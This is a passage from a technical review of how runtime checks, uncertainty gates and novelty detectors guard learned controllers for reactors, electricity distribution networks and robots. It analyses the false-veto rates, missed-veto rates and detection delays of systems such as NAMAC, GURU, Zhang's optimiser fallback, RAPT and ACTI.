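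Lin and colleagues accepted errors of up to about 30 °C in the temperature estimate, more than the forecast margin of 20.9 °C. The largest error in the ten seconds before the recommendation was 13 °C. The tolerance for estimation error should be tighter when the plant is closer to the temperature limit, because an error that is harmless in normal operation can hide a violation during an accident.

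### Pump failures outside the training data

The networks were trained on 1,024 simulated episodes of a single accident, in which one pump always failed in the same way. The episodes varied the response, combining 32 speeds for the healthy pump with 32 temperatures at which to start changing its speed.

Lin and colleagues then tested other failures. When a pump slowed at the rate in the training data but stopped slowing at a different speed, NAMAC correctly predicted whether the fuel would stay below its limit. When a pump slowed more gradually than in training, down to a tenth of the rate, NAMAC sometimes predicted danger when there was none. Faster slowdowns, up to ten times the training rate, leave an operator the least time to recover. In a significant share of the dangerous cases among these, NAMAC predicted that the fuel would stay safe, which counts as a missed veto.

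NAMAC ranks responses by forecast temperature alone, with no score for uncertainty or novelty. A novelty detector might have helped. One input to the forecasting network is the rate at which the fuel temperature changes, and a pump that fails ten times as fast should push that rate beyond anything in the 1,024 episodes. The detector could then have recommended a shutdown before NAMAC tried a response.

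### Comparing the forecast with the result

Once the recommended action begins, NAMAC's discrepancy checker compares the estimated fuel temperature with the forecast. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the checker alerts the operator and recommends a scram. In the version connected to the simulator, it sends the shutdown signal itself. This check needs no measure of novelty. It can detect an unfamiliar pump failure, a wrong forecast or a pump that does not respond to its command, as long as the problem affects the estimated temperature.

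Lin and colleagues left the checker out of the tests on other pump failures. They write that it would detect the unsafe cases and recommend an immediate scram, but they do not report how long detection would take or how hot the fuel would be by then. They also give no value for the permitted difference.

The choice of forecast affects how early the checker can act. NAMAC's forecasting network predicts only the highest temperature of the next 200 seconds. A reading below that maximum during those seconds can't show whether the response is working, because both successful and failing responses can produce it. In the main test, a checker with a tolerance of 10 °C would wait until the estimated temperature reached 674.1 °C, leaving 10.9 °C for the shutdown before the fuel reached its limit. With a tolerance above 20.9 °C, it would act only after the fuel had passed that limit. An alarm at 674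 °C would do the same job without a forecast. A forecast for each second would be more useful, because the checker could detect that the fuel was heating too fast while it was still well below the limit.

Another weakness is that the checker compares the forecast with an estimate from the diagnosis network, and the forecast starts from that network's estimate. Suppose the estimate is always 13 °C too low. The forecast will probably be too low by a similar amount, so the two will agree while the fuel is about 13 °C closer to its limit than either indicates. Lin and colleagues found that the diagnosis network was especially sensitive to the failure of one sodium sensor. If the system also forecast the sodium temperatures and compared them directly with the sensor readings, that part of the check would not depend on the network. This comparison could be slower, because the sodium must first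 carry heat from the fuel to the sensors.

### How delay uses up the margin

Checking an action before it is carried out uses none of the physical margin, because the plant has not yet responded. A check afterwards can detect the error only once the plant has heated up enough to make it noticeable, and the shutdown then takes more time.

Suppose that the fuel temperature rises at a rate r when the model forecast a slower rate f. The difference between the actual and forecast temperatures grows at r − f, so it reaches the tolerance D after D/(r − f) seconds. If the sensors, the software, the operator and the shutdown equipment together take another τ seconds, the temperature rises by

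r × [D/(r − f) + τ]

before the shutdown takes effect.

In an invented example, the fuel is at 650 °C when the action begins, 35 °C below the 685 °C limit. The model forecasts that the temperature will rise by 0.2 °C a second, and the checker allows a difference of 8 °C between the forecast and the measured temperature. The table compares an automatic shutdown that takes 5 seconds with one that takes 20 seconds because an operator has to approve it.

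| Actual rise per second | Time to detect | Rise before detection | Total rise, automatic | Total rise, with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 °C | 40 s | 16 °C | 18 °C | 24 °C |
| 1.0 °C | 10 s | 10 °C | 15 °C | 30 °C |
| 2.0 °C | 4.4 s | 9 °C | 19 °C | 49 °C |

The automatic shutdown keeps the fuel below its limit in every row. With an operator, the fuel in the last row exceeds the limit by 14 °C, although the checker detected that fault soonest. The calculation assumes that the fuel heats at a constant rate and stops heating as soon as the shutdown takes effect, which would not be exactly true in a real reactor.

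The best way to save margin depends on how fast the fault develops. In the slowest case, halving the tolerance saves 8 °C and removing the operator's 15 seconds saves 6 °C. In the fastest case, halving the tolerance saves about 4 °C and removing the 15 seconds saves 30 °C. A smaller tolerance also causes more false alarms, each of which shuts down a reactor that was working properly.

Diagnosis also uses up margin. In the main test, NAMAC monitored the sensors for 10 seconds before recommending an action. Without any action, the fuel temperature would have peaked 53.5 seconds after the fault, so diagnosis took nearly a fifth of the available time. Lin and colleagues also tested a one-second diagnosis, which was easier in their simulation than in a real reactor, where one second of noisy readings may not show clearly how fast the temperature is rising.

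### A physics check before the reactor moves

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) propose using both kinds of check in a microreactor, a transportable reactor with a thermal output of roughly 100 kilowatts. Such a small core stores little heat, so its temperature can change quickly, which leaves little time for a check that waits for an action's effects. GURU is an automation platform built by their company, MSBAI, and its rejection gate for reactors is a research target with no measured results.

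Operators would regulate the reactor's power by rotating drums around its core. One sector of each drum absorbs neutrons and the rest reflects them back. In the proposed design, a learned model proposes and ranks drum movements. A second layer compares the model's predictions with the reactor's current state and demotes the model's proposals when the prediction error passes a threshold. This resembles NAMAC's discrepancy checker, except that here a mismatch counts against the next proposal.

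Before a command reaches the drums, a third layer simulates about 100 variations of the proposed movement using a simplified physical model. Grosvenor and colleagues want detailed simulations to establish this model's error bounds and range of validity in advance. If a movement would break a limit on reactivity or temperature, the system discards it regardless of the learned model's ranking, applies a conventional protective action and alerts the human supervisor. It does the same if the reactor leaves the physical model's range of validity.

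Another application in the same paper supports that last rule. In simulated teams of aircraft, the controller weighed the distance between aircraft against other goals. A later version raised the success rate from 56% to 70% of scenarios, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. Grosvenor and colleagues conclude that separation should become a hard constraint with an independent check. Mowbray and colleagues' penalties allow the same trade-off in principle, although none of their 500 batches showed it.

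The physical model doesn't depend on the learned model's records, but an error in it can still affect all 100 simulations. If the model assumes that every heat pipe works and one has failed, all 100 may predict a safe temperature. The second layer might detect the failure when the reactor's response differs from the forecast, but only after the reactor has lost some of its safety margin.

MSBAI has built simpler versions of some of the parts. In one prototype, a model-predictive controller chooses drum movements using a basic physical model of reactor power and temperature. The prototype uses the same model to score those movements, so it doesn't test an independent veto. In another prototype, a novelty detector trained on normal microreactor data gave higher scores during simulated faults in temperature readings, heat removal and power, which Grosvenor and colleagues call a sanity check.

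A test of the full gate would need to measure its false vetoes, its missed vetoes and how long the 100 simulations take. The time matters as much as the errors because the reactor keeps changing while the simulations run. Grosvenor and colleagues plan to report the learned model's performance separately from the whole system's, which would show how many unsafe proposals the gate stopped.

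## Electricity distribution: handing uncertain states to an optimiser

A physical model can replace a learned controller's action as well as veto it. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) simulates a learned controller for an electricity distribution network, the lower-voltage part of the grid that delivers power to homes and businesses. When the controller's uncertainty is high, an optimiser with a physical model of the network takes over.

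### An hourly schedule

The controller makes a decision for each hour of a day. It sets the output of diesel generators, the charging and discharging of batteries, and two kinds of voltage equipment. Transformer taps change the ratio between the incoming and outgoing voltage. Capacitor banks supply reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but affects voltages along the line. The controller tries to minimise

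price × power bought + Σ (aP² + bP + c) + loss charge × line losses,

where P is a generator's output and a, b and c describe its costs.

Lines and transformers must not carry more than 100% of their rated load, and voltages must stay within limits, which are 5% either side of nominal on one of the test networks. The software clips each command to what the device can do. It can't clip a voltage, which depends on every device and customer on the network, so training discourages violations with a constraint cost:

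C = 1,000 × voltage excess + 1,000 × loading excess + 1,000,000 if the power-flow calculation fails.

Although the weights are equal, loading excess counts more heavily than voltage excess because Zhang measures loading excess in percentage points and voltage excess as a fraction of nominal. A line one percentage point over its rating adds 1,000, while a voltage 1% of nominal past its limit adds 10.

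During training, a multiplier on C grows as long as violations exceed a tolerance. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* lists this technique, Lagrangian relaxation, among those that encourage a controller to obey constraints but can't guarantee it. With these weights, Zhang's trained controller still had an average loading excess of 5.6 percentage points.

### Separating lack of knowledge from ordinary variability

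One neural network, the actor, chooses the action. Several others, the critics, forecast the return, which is the total future reward after deducting operating costs and penalties. Each critic forecasts a distribution of returns because demand and sunshine vary even in familiar conditions. The software runs each critic several times with a few of its units switched off at random, a method called dropout. In the smaller-scale tests, five critics with four runs each gave 20 distributions for every action.

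As in a deep ensemble, the average variance within these distributions measures ordinary variability, and the distance between them measures epistemic uncertainty:

EU = (1/B) Σ ∫ [Q_b(q) − Q*(q)]² dq.

Here B is the number of distributions, Q_b(q) is the return at quantile q of distribution b (q = 0.5 is the median), and Q* is the average of these returns across all B distributions.

Suppose one critic forecasts three equally likely returns of −18, −17 and −16, and another forecasts −20, −17 and −14. Both average −17, so a gate that compared only average forecasts, as BCOOLER's did, would find no disagreement. Zhang's score compares the forecasts at each quantile, so it also reflects the critics' different forecasts of how bad an unlucky day could be. The averages at each quantile are −19, −17 and −15, which gives an EU of 0.67.

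Each critic learns from a target based on its own forecasts, as Ghasemipour and colleagues recommended, and training also rewards the critics for differing from one another. This should make them less likely to share an error, but it also makes how much they disagree depend partly on a training setting. Zhang found that raw scores were not comparable between separately trained ensembles and set a threshold for each one.

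The score combines everything that affects the return, so an unfamiliar electricity price could trigger the gate even if every voltage forecast were sound. BCOOLER, by contrast, had a separate deviation for each temperature limit. The gate also ignores ordinary variability, so it would accept a risky action on a day of familiar but changeable cloud.

### A threshold set on critical states

A real plant supplies few examples of harmful actions for setting a threshold, but a simulator can produce as many as the designer wants. Zhang ran the learned controller from held-out states and compared its long-run results with a reference optimal policy's. A state counts as critical if the learned controller's constraint cost or reward is worse than the reference by more than a set amount, so an action that is merely expensive can make a state critical. In the tests, this amount was three times the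 gap allowed for an acceptable state.

The threshold τ is a low quantile of the uncertainty scores in the critical states. The rule is then

use the optimiser if EU(s, a) ≥ τ; otherwise apply a,

where a is the actor's proposed action in state s.

Suppose there are 200 critical states and the permitted miss rate is 5%. The designer sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets τ to the eleventh score. Ten critical states score below τ and stay with the learned controller, and the other 190 go to the optimiser. The miss rate in calibration is exactly 5%, but with only 200 examples, the rate for new critical states of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, 2021) describes a warning system with a provable limit on this rate, under assumptions that a later section examines.

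Safe states play no part in this calculation. If 10,000 safe states all score below the eleventh critical state, the gate causes no false vetoes. If 7,000 of them score above it, the gate rejects 70% of safe actions. The threshold and the calibration miss rate are the same in both cases. What matters is how well the score separates safe from critical states, as in this calculation with normally distributed scores of equal spread:

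| Gap between average scores, in standard deviations | Safe states rejected at a 5% miss rate | Safe states rejected at a 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 61% |
| 2 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 9% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 0.3% |

A designer who fixes the miss rate should therefore also run the gate on ordinary days and report the false veto rate.

Requiring a large gap can also raise the threshold, because Zhang's calibration states are then all severe, and severe states tend to have higher scores. The gate may therefore miss moderately harmful states more often than the permitted rate.

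### Detecting unfamiliar days

Zhang used two standard test networks. One is a 20-kilovolt network with 2 substations, 153 generators (a third of them solar), 10 batteries and 10 capacitor banks. The other is a 416-volt feeder with 907 connection points, to which Zhang added 51 solar units, 102 controllable generators, 13 batteries and 10 capacitor banks. These additions are a lot of equipment for one low-voltage feeder, but they make the control problem hard. Most of the numerical results come from this feeder.

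Some disturbances add random noise to the controller's readings or imitate an attacker who manipulates sensors. Others change the physical conditions through surges in demand, sudden losses of solar power, price spikes, steep evening peaks and surplus solar generation. Zhang also altered the rhythm of the daily curves, generated mildly unusual days with an autoencoder, and used real records from outside the training data, including London smart-meter readings and American solar measurements. Zhang rescaled the London data to the feeder's usual daily energy use, so they test an unfamiliar pattern of demand more than an unfamiliar amount.

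The uncertainty score separated unfamiliar days from ordinary ones well. Its AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar day scores higher than a random ordinary one, was 0.986 with 11 critics and 0.979 with five. Four simple novelty detectors did nearly as well, at 0.967 to 0.977, and three of them beat the seven-critic version, so detecting novelty would not by itself justify the added complexity of the critics.

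The score did much better at ranking days by the harm that followed. Its rank correlation was 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with extra constraint cost. The novelty detectors' correlations were between −0.16 and −0.22 with lost reward and between 0.04 and 0.11 with extra constraint cost. This supports the argument of Dario and colleagues that resemblance to the training data is a rough proxy for accuracy. A mild, sunny day may be rare in the records but easy to manage, and the critics' forecasts of its return can still agree. A correlation of 0.46 still leaves many days out of order, so a gate that has to catch nearly all the harmful days will also catch many harmless ones.

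### What the handovers bought

With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the held-out episodes, each a simulated day. In critical states, the handover removed 94.0% of the gap in constraint cost between the learned controller and the reference, and 90.7% of the gap in reward. With a permitted miss rate of 20%, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the constraint-cost gap.

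These percentages look less impressive when compared with a random gate. If the optimiser removes the whole gap whenever it takes over, handing over a random 75.8% of days, the same share as at the stricter setting, would remove about 75.8% of the gap. On that assumption, the uncertainty score added about 18 percentage points at the stricter setting and 26 at the looser one. The stricter setting handed over another 14% of days but removed only another 6% of the gap.

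Zhang does not report how many handovers were false vetoes, or what share of the held-out days were ordinary. If most of those days were disturbed, a real network would need the fallback less often than 75.8% of the time. The detection results suggest that ordinary days seldom score as high as disturbed ones, but the fallback threshold could be lower than the one that best separates the two groups.

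The published results also give the improvements in operating cost and violations as shares of a gap, not as totals with and without the fallback. The only absolute figure for the learned controller on disturbed days is a median constraint cost of 1,887. If this is a simple total over the day, overloads adding up to 1.9 percentage points would produce it.

On the 416-volt feeder, an offline model-predictive controller had no violations in any evaluated episode and an average reward of −16.53. With one choice of penalty weights, the learned controller's reward was −17.58, about 6% worse. Zhang defines reward as negative operating cost, so the conventional method was both cheaper and safer in this comparison. The remaining argument for the learned controller is speed, because a trained network produces an action almost immediately.

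Frequent fallback to the optimiser also weakens that argument. The operator has to keep the optimiser, its network model and its measurements ready at all times, even when the learned controller is in use. If the optimiser can run on three days out of four, it can probably run every day.

Each handover may also cause wear that the simulation leaves out. The rule has no latch and no lower threshold for returning control, so control could pass back and forth every hour. The operating cost includes no charge for moving transformer taps or switching capacitors, although both wear out with use.

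The optimiser also plans for only one hour at a time. Suppose a battery is charged at 7 a.m., and electricity costs 1.558 times as much from 8 a.m., the ratio in Zhang's first network. Discharging the battery immediately reduces this hour's bill, so an optimiser that assigns no value to stored energy will do so. The same energy would have saved 56% more an hour later, and the battery will be empty when the learned controller resumes control. The large reduction in the reward gap suggests that this did little harm in Zhang's tests, but it could matter more on a network with larger batteries.

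### Whether the optimiser finishes in time

The optimiser solves an optimal power flow problem, finding the cheapest device settings that satisfy the network's physical equations and limits. Transformer taps and capacitor banks can only be set in whole steps, which makes the search harder. Zhang's 20-kilovolt network has two transformers with 19 tap positions each and ten capacitor banks with four steps each, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations of these settings alone. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the time this takes can vary a lot between network states.

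Zhang gives no solution times, but other studies suggest that an hour is usually enough. In *Bi-Level Volt-VAR Optimization to Coordinate Smart Inverters with Voltage Control Devices* (2019), the slower of two optimisation stages took about 2 minutes on a network with 123 connection points and 20 minutes on one with 329. The 20-minute run was too slow for the study's 15-minute decisions, but simplifying the network cut the time to at most 9 minutes. *Coordination of OLTC and Smart Inverters for Optimal Voltage Regulation* (2020) reports solution times of 0.95 seconds for 120 nodes and 127 seconds for 2,844. *Enhanced Optimal Power Flow Using a Trained Neural Network Surrogate* (2026) brings the time below a second on a realistic low-voltage network by replacing the power-flow equations inside the optimiser with a neural network. However, using this optimiser as a fallback would reintroduce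 a learned model's errors in unfamiliar conditions.

These problems differ from Zhang's in size, devices and computers, so they don't prove that Zhang's optimiser would finish in time. But they make speed a weak reason to prefer a learned controller for hourly decisions. If decisions had to be made more often, the case for learning would be stronger, and the system would also need a fallback for when the optimiser misses its deadline, such as holding the last safe settings.

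### When the optimiser's model is wrong too

To make the problem manageable, Zhang's optimiser relaxes one of the physical equations. For each line, physics requires

v × l = P² + Q²,

where v is the squared voltage, l the squared current, and P and Q the active and reactive power. The relaxed version requires only that the left side be at least as large as the right. The solver may then assume more current than would really flow. That fictitious current adds losses and lowers the calculated voltage further down the line, so a plan can meet an upper voltage limit on paper and break it on the network.

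Gan, Li and Topcu (2013) prove in *Exact Convex Relaxation of Optimal Power Flow in Radial Networks* that the relaxed problem gives the true answer for tree-shaped networks if engineers first shrink the permitted range slightly and the network meets a condition they can check in advance. The condition matters most when there is surplus local generation. *Exact Distribution Optimal Power Flow (D-OPF) Model using Convex Iteration Technique* (2019) maximised solar output on two test feeders and got relaxed solutions that violated the original equation. Surplus solar generation is also one of the disturbances that Zhang's gate should detect, so the optimiser may take over when its relaxation is least reliable. Zhang calculated violations with the full equations, and the fallback still removed most of them, which is good evidence that the relaxation did no great harm on average in those tests.

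A wrong network model is harder to rule out. In *Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids* (2019), Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues tried an optimal power flow solver on a small real feeder in Denmark. They had accurate cable data and measured all the loads, which few distribution companies can do. Even so, the voltage at the end of the feeder stayed above its limit because the model did not quite match the grid.

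An invented example shows how little error this takes. A solar farm sends 40 kW through a cable to a 400-volt substation, and the optimiser's model gives the cable a resistance of 0.20 ohms. Ignoring reactive power, the voltage rise is roughly

resistance × power / voltage = 0.20 × 40,000 / 400 = 20 volts,

or 5%, which is exactly at the limit. If a corroded joint has raised the resistance to 0.24 ohms, the rise is 24 volts, or 6%. Planning for a 4% rise would have left enough margin for this error, at the price of less solar power.

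*Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) reports that mistakes in customer records about which of the three phases supplies a customer damaged voltage estimates more than errors of up to 20% in line parameters did. Zhang's low-voltage test assumes equal load on all three phases and so excludes this problem.

Whether the fallback is any help depends on what made the state unfamiliar.

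| Change | Effect on the learned controller | Effect on the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual demand, correctly measured | Unfamiliar inputs | None: its model still holds |
| Large solar surplus | Unfamiliar inputs | Its relaxation may fail |
| Moved switch, aged cable or rewired customer | Inputs may still look normal | Its network model is wrong |
| Faulty or falsified readings | Wrong inputs | Wrong inputs, unless it has separate sensors |

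Zhang's introduction lists ageing cables and connectors as causes of unfamiliar conditions, but the tests change demand, generation, prices and readings, not the network, so the third row remains untested. Zhang also does not specify whether the optimiser received the true or corrupted readings in the sensor tests. If a false voltage reading trips the gate and the optimiser plans from the same reading, the handover replaces one action based on false data with another.

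Ortmann and colleagues tested a method that needs much less information. Every ten seconds, it measures the voltages and updates a running total of each excess,

λ(t + 1) = max{0, λ(t) + α [v(t) − v_max]},

where α sets the speed of the response. The larger λ becomes, the more reactive power the inverters absorb, which lowers the voltage. The method doesn't need to know the loads, because it keeps correcting until the measured excess disappears. It brought the voltages within limits even when the team replaced its model of the feeder with a table in which every entry was 1, and the controller's cost was then within 12% of the optimum.

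The experiment lasted only 21 minutes and used three inverters. The method takes a little time to remove excess voltage, and it controlled only reactive power, so it can't replace an optimiser that schedules generators and batteries. In the simulations of *From droop to optimality* (2023), a sunny day with 3.5 times today's solar capacity produced voltages that no reactive-power setting could bring within limits. A fallback would then have to cut solar output or use other equipment. But voltage feedback could run beneath Zhang's optimiser and correct some of its errors, though it would still depend on accurate voltage sensors.

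A simpler check could reduce the number of handovers. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates one step of each proposed action and blocks it, taking no action instead, if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. Zhang's gate could run a similar calculation on an uncertain action before calling the optimiser, and accept the action if voltages and loads stayed well within limits. Calculating the effect of one action takes far less computation than searching for the best one. Both the check and the optimiser would depend on the network model, so the check would reduce false vetoes but wouldn't help when that model is wrong.

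## Novelty detectors tested on robots and simulated control tasks

In Zhang's tests on an electricity network, simple novelty detectors detected unfamiliar days well but could barely rank them by the harm that followed. Researchers can test such detectors more thoroughly on robots and simulated machines, because they can inject thousands of faults and a simulated crash does no damage.

### How RAPT recognises an unfamiliar movement

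In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) describe a humanoid robot in their laboratory that carried a load its training had not covered. Its learned controller made it move suddenly and fast, and it nearly hit itself. Their monitor, the Recurrent Anomaly Probabilistic Trajectory Model, runs alongside the controller of a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and checks 50 times a second whether the robot is moving as it did in simulation.

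The team ran a trained controller in a simulator and recorded normal movement, with 96 sensor readings per step for walking and 154 for dancing. RAPT is a kind of autoencoder with a memory. It encodes the current readings together with a summary of the recent past, then reconstructs the current readings from that encoding. The memory lets it detect a normal posture that comes at the wrong moment in a stride. For each reading, RAPT outputs an expected value and a variance. Apart from a constant, the score is the formula from the first section for training a network that estimates its own variance. One term in it is the squared error divided by twice the variance. If the expected knee angle is 0.30 ± 0.02 radians and the sensor reads 0.40, that term is 12.5. At a point in the stride where the knee normally varies by ± 0.10, the same error gives only 0.5.

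The simulator never matches the robot exactly, so the robot first performs the task normally for a short calibration run, about 2.3 minutes for walking. RAPT then raises an alarm if any of three things happens:

- One reading's score exceeds its highest calibration value by more than five standard deviations.
- The average score exceeds its highest calibration value by more than three standard deviations.
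- A reading leaves its recorded range, widened by 20% at each end.

The allowance for single readings is wide because there are so many readings. If each of 96 independent readings had a threshold at its 99th percentile, at least one would exceed its threshold on 62% of normal steps. The third test, which Munn and colleagues call a hard safety envelope, is also a novelty detector, because its bounds come from recorded movements rather than from what the hardware can withstand.

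An alarm makes the robot stop, fall in a controlled way or carry out a recovery movement.

### False alarms per hour

A false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that set off a detector, so its meaning depends on what counts as a case. Munn and colleagues compared detectors at a limit of 0.5% of episodes. In their released dataset, *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark*, a walking episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and a dancing episode lasts 30 seconds. The limit therefore allows one false alarm in 200 episodes, which is one every 67 minutes of walking or every 100 minutes of dancing. A limit of 0.5% of steps would allow 900 false alarms an hour.

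| False-positive rate per step | At 50 steps a second | At one step every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 an hour | 14 a day |
| 0.5% | 900 an hour | 10 a week |
| 0.01% | 18 an hour | 10 a year |
| 0.0005% | 0.9 an hour | 1 in two years |

These figures count every flagged step. Flagged steps tend to come in runs, so an operator would see fewer separate alarms.

At the 0.5% limit, RAPT detected 74% of faulty walking episodes in simulation, and 67% and 75% in two dances. The faults included frozen and drifting sensors, delayed readings, altered motors, pushes and changes in floor friction. Munn and colleagues report that the detection rate was 37% better than the strongest competing method's. If one episode in 1,000 were faulty, a detector with a 70% detection rate at this limit would raise about seven false alarms for every correct one.

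A limit this strict is also hard to set accurately, because 0.5% of a pool of 300 normal episodes is only one and a half episodes. The team found that one or two near-falls determined the threshold for one of the dances and made the result unstable. They enlarged that dance's pool to 837 normal episodes, but that still leaves only about four above the threshold.

### Seventy-eight trials on a real robot

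The team then ran 15 normal and 63 faulty trials on the robot and compared RAPT with three established methods. SVDD learns a boundary around normal data, an isolation forest flags readings that a few random splits can separate from the rest, and an LSTM-VAE is another autoencoder with a memory.

| Detector | Faulty trials detected, of 63 | False alarms in 15 normal trials |
|---|---|---|
| SVDD | 18 | 9 |
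| Isolation forest | 16 | 2 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| RAPT without the range test | 54 | 1 |
| RAPT with the range test | 56 | 1 |

RAPT's advantage over these methods is too large to be luck, but its false-positive rate is much less certain. One false alarm in 15 trials is 6.7%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, so the trials can't confirm the 0.5% limit. The false alarm came in a ten-minute run that the team had deliberately made difficult.

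A fourth method, PatchAD, needs a longer history of readings, so the team could compare it on only 27 trials. On these, PatchAD detected 42% of the faults, RAPT alone 67%, and RAPT with the range test 75%. RAPT's rates here are well below its overall results, which suggests that the short trials left out of this comparison were easier. A safety stop had ended many of those trials early. The lower figures are probably more relevant to slow plants, where faults often develop gradually.

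RAPT takes about 1.6 milliseconds per check, well within the 20 milliseconds between steps. The time from a fault to its alarm matters more, but the released logs from the real robot don't record when each fault began. Several of these logs last only 1 to 22 steps, less than half a second, because the fault made the robot unstable immediately. An alarm in such a trial counts as a detection even if it comes too late to prevent a fall.

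Separate scores for each reading also help engineers find the cause of a problem. While setting up the robot, the team used RAPT to discover poorly tuned wrist motors. For 14 of 16 real failures, a language model given a trace of the suspicious readings included the right cause, out of 21 categories, in its first three guesses.

### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold, usually by AUROC. Zhang used it to measure how often unfamiliar days scored higher than ordinary ones. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is also the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate at every possible threshold, including thresholds that no operator would use.

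A small drop in AUROC can conceal a larger drop in detection rate. When RAPT is trained on a quarter of the data, its AUROC for walking falls only from 0.911 to 0.891, but its detection rate at the 0.5% limit falls from 70% to 57%.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander. Its measures include the false-positive rate with the threshold set to catch 95% of abnormal steps, and the delay, which is the number of steps from the start of a fault to the first alarm at the detector's own threshold. The table gives the detector with the highest AUROC for each of five faults. PEDM, a probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, samples forecasts of the next state from several networks and scores each step by the smallest forecast error. An episode ends 334 steps after the fault begins, so delays near 334 mean the alarm hardly ever sounded.

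| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Statistics of recent readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Stuck engine command | Density estimate | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Exaggerated movement | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Gradual change in movement | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |

PEDM separated exaggerated movements from normal ones well, but it usually raised the alarm near the end of the episode because its threshold was the highest score in a held-out set of normal data. A lower threshold would raise the alarm sooner but also cause more false alarms in normal flight. The density estimate has an AUROC of 0.919 for the stuck engine command, but it flags half of all normal steps when its threshold is set to catch 95% of abnormal ones.

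Rare faults make this much worse. Precision, the share of alarms that are genuine, is

D p / [D p + F (1 − p)],

where D is the detection rate, F the false-positive rate and p the share of cases that are abnormal. With D = 0.95 and F = 0.51, precision is 65% if half the cases are abnormal. If one in 1,000 is abnormal, it is 0.2%, or more than 500 false alarms for each real one. On a chiller plant that makes a decision every five minutes, the detector would interrupt normal operation about 147 times a day.

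The precision-recall area (AUPRC) is the area under the curve of precision against recall (the detection rate). Unlike AUROC, it falls as abnormal cases become rarer. But Mittag and colleagues calculated it with equal numbers of normal and abnormal steps, so the density estimate's area of 0.941 for the stuck engine command doesn't measure how well the estimate would perform on a plant where faults are rare.

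### Comparing the same moment in two runs

A detector's score can rise during a normal episode, such as when the lander nears the ground. If researchers compare the steps after a fault with the steps before it, this rise looks as if the detector has caught the fault. In the lander tests, a detector that measures how fast similar movements diverge had an AUROC of 0.901 on this comparison. When Mittag and colleagues pretended that a fault had begun partway through normal episodes, its AUROC was still 0.812.

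They therefore compared each score with the score from the same step of a fault-free run with the same random seed. With this comparison, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing.

### Predicting transitions forwards and backwards

The same researchers used matched times to test an idea of their own. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action. A large error may mean that something has changed, or only that normal movement is hard to predict at that point, as when a foot hits the ground. A reverse model, which works back from the next state to the current one, might find the same moments difficult. Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other should then cancel the shared difficulty and leave a clearer sign of novelty:

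i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a).

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state, while q_f and q_r are the likelihoods from the forward and reverse models. In an invented example, both log-likelihoods are −8 when a foot lands normally, so i = 0, although the low forward likelihood alone would suggest an anomaly. With a faulty motor, they might be −8 and −3, which gives i = −5.

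In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) turned this into a detector called ACTI. It measures how many standard deviations i is from its normal value at that point in an episode, and averages the last 20 results. They tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including the lander, a humanoid and a simple video game. The main comparison used four faults: sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings and a stuck actuator.

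ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.864 for ensemble disagreement. Ensemble disagreement doesn't compare the forecasts with what happened next, so it can miss faults such as a stuck actuator, because the networks may keep making similar forecasts that are wrong.

The team also tested a forward-only version, without the reverse model but with the same network size, calibration and averaging. It did at least as well, so the original result does not show that the reverse model helped.

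| Measure | ACTI minus forward-only | 95% interval | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | −0.002 | −0.004 to 0.001 | No |
| Precision-recall area | −0.004 | −0.005 to −0.002 | Yes, favours forward-only |
| False positives at 95% detection | +0.6 points | 0.0 to 1.1 points | No |
| Delay | +2.2 steps | 1.4 to 3.2 steps | Yes, favours forward-only |

The differences are small, and the two insignificant results don't prove that the detectors are equivalent. But the reverse model needs extra training and had no demonstrated benefit, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the forward-only version. They suggest that calibrating for each moment of an episode had already removed much of the shared difficulty. The two models also learn from the same transitions, so the reverse model may add little information.

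Most of ACTI's measured gains came from simpler choices. At the middle severity of fault, averaging over 20 steps raised AUROC by 0.040 and calibrating for each moment raised it by 0.009. Including the action raised it by 0.010 across all severities. In an earlier pilot, with one trained controller and no matched times, the estimated gain from including the action was 0.09. The main study used ten separately trained controllers for each task. The team chose the severity of each fault from its effect on the movement before running any detector, so they could not choose severities that favoured their own.

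At the thresholds used in the tests, most detectors, including ACTI, would still raise too many false alarms to be usable on a robot. They flag about 5% of normal steps, or 9,000 an hour at 50 steps a second. Flagging so many steps also shortens the measured delays. An alarm that sounded at random on 5% of steps would first sound after about 20 steps on average, compared with 11 for ACTI. Meeting RAPT's limit for walking would require a false-positive rate about 10,000 times lower, which would lengthen the delays.

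The study also provides little evidence about delayed readings, which the team could not test consistently in four of the six tasks. On the other two, ACTI's AUROC was only about 0.68. Delayed readings can easily occur in a plant. For example, BCOOLER's software filled gaps with recent sensor values.

### Novelty and danger

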